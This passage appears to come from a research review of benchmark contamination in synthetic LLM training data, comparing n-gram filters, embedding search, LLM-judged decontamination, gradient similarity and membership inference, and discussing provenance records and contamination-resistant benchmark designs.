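The longest run of text that the two versions share is "muffins for her friends", which is 25 characters with the spaces on either side. The reworded question would therefore pass all of the developer-disclosed tests that Spiesberger and colleagues list. DeepSeek looked for shared runs of 10 words or tokens for R1, OpenAI used 13 for GPT-3, and Anthropic used 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters.

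A filter that looked for runs of four words instead would delete any text containing "at the farmers' market". Longer runs also cause false matches. Two different MMLU questions about group theory offer the same four combinations of "True" and "False" as answers, so a 10-gram test matches them. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a large synthetic corpus of science and mathematics text, reports that all 190 apparent matches its developers inspected with a reading benchmark were false.

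Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such filters miss by running reproductions of several on the semantic duplicates they had confirmed in Olmo 3's training data. The table shows the share of duplicate pairs each filter removed. The last row also includes two methods not listed here.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 shared characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13-gram overlap) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
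| Olmo 3 (full pipeline) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full pipeline) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Code embeddings, cut-off 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates are so low partly because the definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm, which word filters aren't designed to detect. But about 22% of the MBPP sample were close restatements and ordinary paraphrases, and all the filters together still removed only 0.57% of the MBPP pairs. The Olmo team had also filtered its data beforehand, which may have removed some of the easiest copies and so made the filters seem less effective than they would on raw data.

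### Comparing meanings

Embedding similarity should do better on the duck question, but only with a suitable cut-off. Yang and colleagues found that no single cut-off worked across MMLU. Different questions in abstract algebra resemble one another closely, so a cut-off of 0.4 would flag many that aren't duplicates. A cut-off of 0.8 suits algebra but misses many reworded questions in sociology. For coding problems, Spiesberger and colleagues found almost no duplicates below 0.35 and a steep rise between 0.4 and 0.7. They suggest a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.6.

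Even a low rate of false alarms adds up in a large dataset. If a filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000 unrelated texts for each test question, it would produce 210 false alarms per question in a dataset of 2.1 million examples, the size of Olmo 3's instruction data. Across GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the total could reach 277,000, or 13% of the dataset.

Yang and colleagues therefore use embeddings only to make a shortlist. Their method, the LLM decontaminator, works like this:

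1. An embedding model turns every training item and every test question into a vector.
2. For each test question, a search finds the k training items with the most similar vectors.
3. A strong model such as GPT-4 reads the test question beside each of the k items and answers "True" if the item could be a rephrased version.
4. The script collects the pairs marked "True", so that the developer can remove those items.

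For the duck question, the search should put the reworded version on the shortlist, and the judge only has to detect that the story and the sums are the same. The judge runs k times per test question, however large the training set is. For GSM8K with k = 1, that is 1,319 runs, whereas comparing every question with each of 2.1 million examples would take 2.8 billion. Computing the vectors may then take more compute than running the judge. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight Nvidia H100 chips to embed 260 gigabytes of text.

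Yang and colleagues tested the methods on sets of 200 pairs, half of them rephrased questions and half random pairs. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates) and recall (the share of real duplicates that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows four of the sets. The embedding model in the middle row was trained mainly on English.

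| Method | US history, reworded | US history, in Chinese | HumanEval, reworded | HumanEval, in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.805 | 0 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

The LLM decontaminator is clearly the best of the three, but random pairs are easier to reject than the near misses on a real shortlist. With k = 1, which Yang and colleagues used for CodeAlpaca, the method checks only the closest match to each test question, so it can miss a duplicate that ranks second. If a question has several duplicates, the method flags at most one, and deleting that item may leave the others in place.

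Running a large model on every candidate takes a lot of compute if k is high. Spiesberger and colleagues instead trained two smaller open models to judge candidates, each on about 13,000 labelled pairs. The one for MBPP found 89% of the duplicates in a validation set, and 98% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. However, the labels came from Gemini, so these figures measure agreement with Gemini. A quarter of the validation pairs were also duplicates, far more than a developer would usually encounter. The classifier wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 non-duplicates. At that rate, if only 1% of 10,000 candidates were duplicates, it would find about 89 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 71 others, so only about 56% of its flags would be right.

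At least one developer now uses this kind of search in production. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes shortlisting items by two measures of similarity and then having a model judge them. The developers removed only the items that the model judged severely contaminated, so milder cases stayed in. They removed 20,671 items, about 0.09% of the data used after pretraining. Those items matched 1,808 test questions, or 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

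### Comparing effects on the model

Two texts can look alike without teaching the same thing, and can look different while teaching it. Gradient similarity tries to measure the teaching directly. The gradient of an example's loss is a list of numbers that describes how the loss changes with each of the model's weights. If g is the gradient for a training item and h the gradient for a test question, one small training step on the item changes the loss on the test question by about

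−η (g · h)

where η is the learning rate. A large positive g · h means that training on the item makes the model better at the test question. Researchers often divide by the lengths of g and h, which gives a cosine like the one for embeddings.

Training on the reworded duck question should move the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the original. Training on a version with a new story, like those in Factory-GSM, might too, depending on how the model solves such problems. The effect can therefore differ between models and change during training.

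Thankaraj and colleagues found that gradient similarity detected specialization on a benchmark better than embedding-based decontamination did, though imperfectly. It also requires far more computing resources, since the full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model has 7 billion entries, compared with a few thousand in a typical embedding, and computing it requires access to the weights. Yang and colleagues had dismissed influence functions, a related way to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, as impractical for this reason.

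### Testing only the model

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in its answers. The simplest sign is that the model recites benchmark questions, but a model trained only on reworded questions probably wouldn't recite the originals, so a lack of recitation doesn't rule out contamination.

Membership inference uses subtler signs that a model was trained on a benchmark item. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a stand-in model on half of a coding benchmark and record its answers to both halves. They then train a classifier to predict from an answer whether the stand-in had seen the question. The classifier uses whether the code passes its tests, how closely it resembles the reference solution and the probability the model assigned to its own output. Finally, they apply the classifier to the suspect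 model's answers.

The classifier identified more than 65% of 108 problems that other researchers had already found in the training data of StarCoder-7B, an open coding model. An earlier method that relied on probability alone was right only 40% to 50% of the time. The 65% counts only known leaks, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier reports a leak that didn't happen. The method also needs the probabilities of the output tokens, which some companies don't provide. It also depends on a difference between seen and unseen questions, which may not exist. In the MuSR experiment, training on half of the murder mysteries raised scores on both halves equally.

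A third approach checks whether a model is less accurate on paraphrases than on the original questions, but it fails if the model trained on the paraphrases. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on reworded versions of the entire GSM8K test, and it then got nearly all the original questions right. It would presumably do about as well on the reworded ones, so the gap would be close to zero.

### What a clean result establishes

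Developers often report finding few benchmark items when they search their data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small models rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists and mathematics problems, and looked for 10-gram overlaps with their benchmarks. In the worst case, tutorials written by Llama 3.2, they flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents (0.057%), which they call negligible. The rewritten text had an average of 735 flagged documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the original web pages, and they conclude that rewriting doesn't amplify contamination.

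The audit is fairly good evidence that the generators rarely copied benchmark questions word for word, since the count would probably have risen if they had, but it is poor evidence about reworded questions. Suppose one of the web pages contained the duck question and the generator reworded it as Yang and colleagues did. The count would fall by one, although a student model could still learn the answer from the new version. We would therefore expect a small drop after rewriting whether or not the questions survived in reworded form.

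A low percentage of documents can also hide a much higher percentage of test questions, as it did with CodeAlpaca and HumanEval.

The audit also doesn't cover practice in a test's style. The mathematics prompt specifies a word problem that needs several steps of basic arithmetic, with a worked solution, which also describes GSM8K. Students trained on this data scored up to 14.3 on GSM8K, compared with 10.9 for students trained on DCLM, the best ordinary web data in the study. A 10-gram search can't show whether they had become better at arithmetic or just more used to the format. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing data's general quality with its fit to a benchmark's format.

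*QVAC Genesis III* reports that the same kind of search found 17 contaminated documents among 159.6 million, and draws the stronger conclusion that its benchmark scores are trustworthy. The 17 documents contain GSM8K and MMLU questions that the generator had reproduced verbatim, but a search for matching tokens can't rule out others that it reproduced in different words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, is more careful. Its highest contamination rate was 0.026% of documents, and it says that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

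### A detector for similar concepts

Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, proposes a detector for synthetic data that also looks for material with no test question behind it, only similar concepts. It works on four levels:

1. It averages the log-probabilities of the 20% of tokens in a test question that the model found least likely. If the model gave even "muffins" a high probability, it has probably seen the duck question.
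2. It flags a training item if its embedding is close to a test question's, it falls in the same cluster and its cluster is unusually dense.
3. It compares the reasoning steps in worked solutions, using overlaps between their n-grams.
4. It measures how far the model's accuracy drops on five paraphrases of each test question.

Mehta built test data from 200 MMLU questions, 150 GSM8K problems and 100 HumanEval tasks. The detector's F1 was 0.960 on exact copies, 0.875 on paraphrases, 0.755 on conceptually similar data and 0.650 on data with similar reasoning. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.755 means that about a quarter of the flagged items are clean and the detector misses about a quarter of the contaminated ones.

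The abstract reports an average improvement of 26.5% over the best existing methods. That is the difference between the 0.755 scored by the paper's method and the 0.490 scored by embedding similarity on conceptually similar data. But the paper's table lists the LLM decontaminator at 0.550 on the same data, so the gain over the best rival is 20.5 points. The paper also gives 0.490 as the best rival's score on each of the three benchmarks, and identical scores would be very unlikely if Mehta had measured them separately.

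The competing detectors may also have been set up badly. Embedding similarity scored only 0.520 on exact copies, which should be the easiest case because a copy has the same vector as the original. Yang and colleagues got at least 0.98 with one embedding model on unchanged MMLU questions. The LLM decontaminator scored 0.780 on exact copies in Mehta's test and 1 in Yang's. Different test sets could explain some of these gaps, but the comparison probably makes the new detector look better than it is.

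The results don't show how much each level contributes. The fourth level can't identify which training items to remove, because it produces one figure for a whole benchmark. Mehta acknowledges that real contamination may differ from the constructed examples. The stated speed is 1,000 items in about 15 minutes on one older Nvidia V100 chip. At that rate, AgentInstruct's 22 million new pairs would take 5,500 chip-hours, which a company could afford, though the expense isn't trivial.

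### Whether similar concepts should count

Mehta's third test counts data as contaminated if it covers similar types of math problems or related programming tasks, even when it doesn't paraphrase any test question. By that standard, any good set of arithmetic exercises would count as contaminated with GSM8K.

There is a reasonable case for a broad definition, since the MuSR experiment suggests that similar data can make a score misleading even if it contains no test question. But if a developer deletes all the data that teaches a skill, the model won't learn it. At the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for MBPP, duplicates of 427 problems could make up as much as 17% of the data, though one text can duplicate several problems. Much of that 17% would be ordinary beginner Python. Spiesberger and colleagues also mention the objection that developers may want to cover every common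 task in training, which would make generalizing to new kinds of problem less important.

It seems sensible to remove reworded versions of the duck question, because a student model could learn the answer to that test item from them. A problem with the same story and different numbers is harder to classify, but removing it does little harm. Other problems that involve subtraction and multiplication should stay, because models learn arithmetic from them.

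The next step is to measure how these benchmark items affect the score. Angulo and colleagues argue that the limit depends on what the score is meant to show. If scores drop on changed questions by more than chance would explain, they treat the drop as evidence, but not proof, that the model relied on familiar patterns.

### What a pipeline can do

A developer should screen the seeds as well as the outputs. A test question among the seeds still has its original wording, so even a 13-gram search can find it, but one round of evolving may reword it enough that the search misses it. The outputs need a separate search because the generator can reproduce test questions that were never among the seeds. The developer should also screen any other data that steers the generator. *Optimsyn* (2026) used a validation set to improve its generation rules, and screened that set against the benchmarks with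 exact phrases, 5-grams and embeddings.

Screening works only for benchmarks that the developer knows about and chooses to protect. *K2-Horizon* scanned its data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 it reports results on. This protects its reported scores, but anyone who later tests the model on one of the other 190 could get an inflated result.

Developers should also record which model wrote each example, from which seed and with which prompt. Such a record would have shown whether the evolved code dataset that overlapped with most of HumanEval had used HumanEval questions as seeds. If a generator turns out to have memorized a test, developers could use the record to remove its data. They could also use it to find data from generators that share the student's base model, since this data could pass on hidden traits that no content filter can detect. The record can't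 show what the generator was trained on, which is secret for most commercial models.

Angulo and colleagues offer a disclosure form for benchmark scores in which "unknown" is an acceptable answer. None of the 41 documents they audited addressed all five of their contamination types, though their two coders often disagreed about how to apply the categories.

No search finds every benchmark item, so scores should also be checked with questions that the generator can't have seen. Yang and colleagues recommend new tests that are used only once, such as problems from weekly programming competitions. LBPP was written as a new test, but it was much harder than the ones it was meant to check. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, cite a private equivalent of GSM8K on which some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower than on the public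 version. They also point out that replacing questions takes a lot of work and makes it hard to compare scores over time. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting the score on a second benchmark from the same field, which takes less work, but the model must score well above chance on it.

Keeping a test private avoids some of this. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes a leaderboard and a few examples but not its test questions, so outsiders can't check the questions or the grading. Angulo and colleagues note that even a private test in medical genetics may draw on published case reports in the model's training data, and that a model with web access may look up answers during the test.

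### Benchmarks that models can't train on

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmark questions in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. When a language model processes a question, each layer stores two vectors for every token, called a key and a value. The model can generate the answer from just these vectors and one more internal state for the last token, without the text. Standard training requires the text because it computes the loss and the model's internal states from the tokens. A benchmark could therefore consist of the stored vectors and the correct answers, with no readable questions.

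The vectors work only with the model that produced them. The researchers suggest producing them with one widely used model, the anchor, and using linear maps to translate them for other models. They cite evidence that different networks develop similar internal representations, but they propose a research programme and do not report a working benchmark. Translation errors could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability, and models similar to the anchor would have an advantage.

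Secrecy looks like the harder problem. The proposal requires that the questions be too difficult or expensive to recover at scale. In a standard language model, however, a token's key and value in the first layer depend only on that token and its position. Anyone with the anchor's weights could compute them for every token in the vocabulary and look up the question one token at a time. For a 100-token question and a vocabulary of 128,000, that takes at most 12.8 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. It might be even easier to load the vectors into the anchor and ask it to repeat the question.
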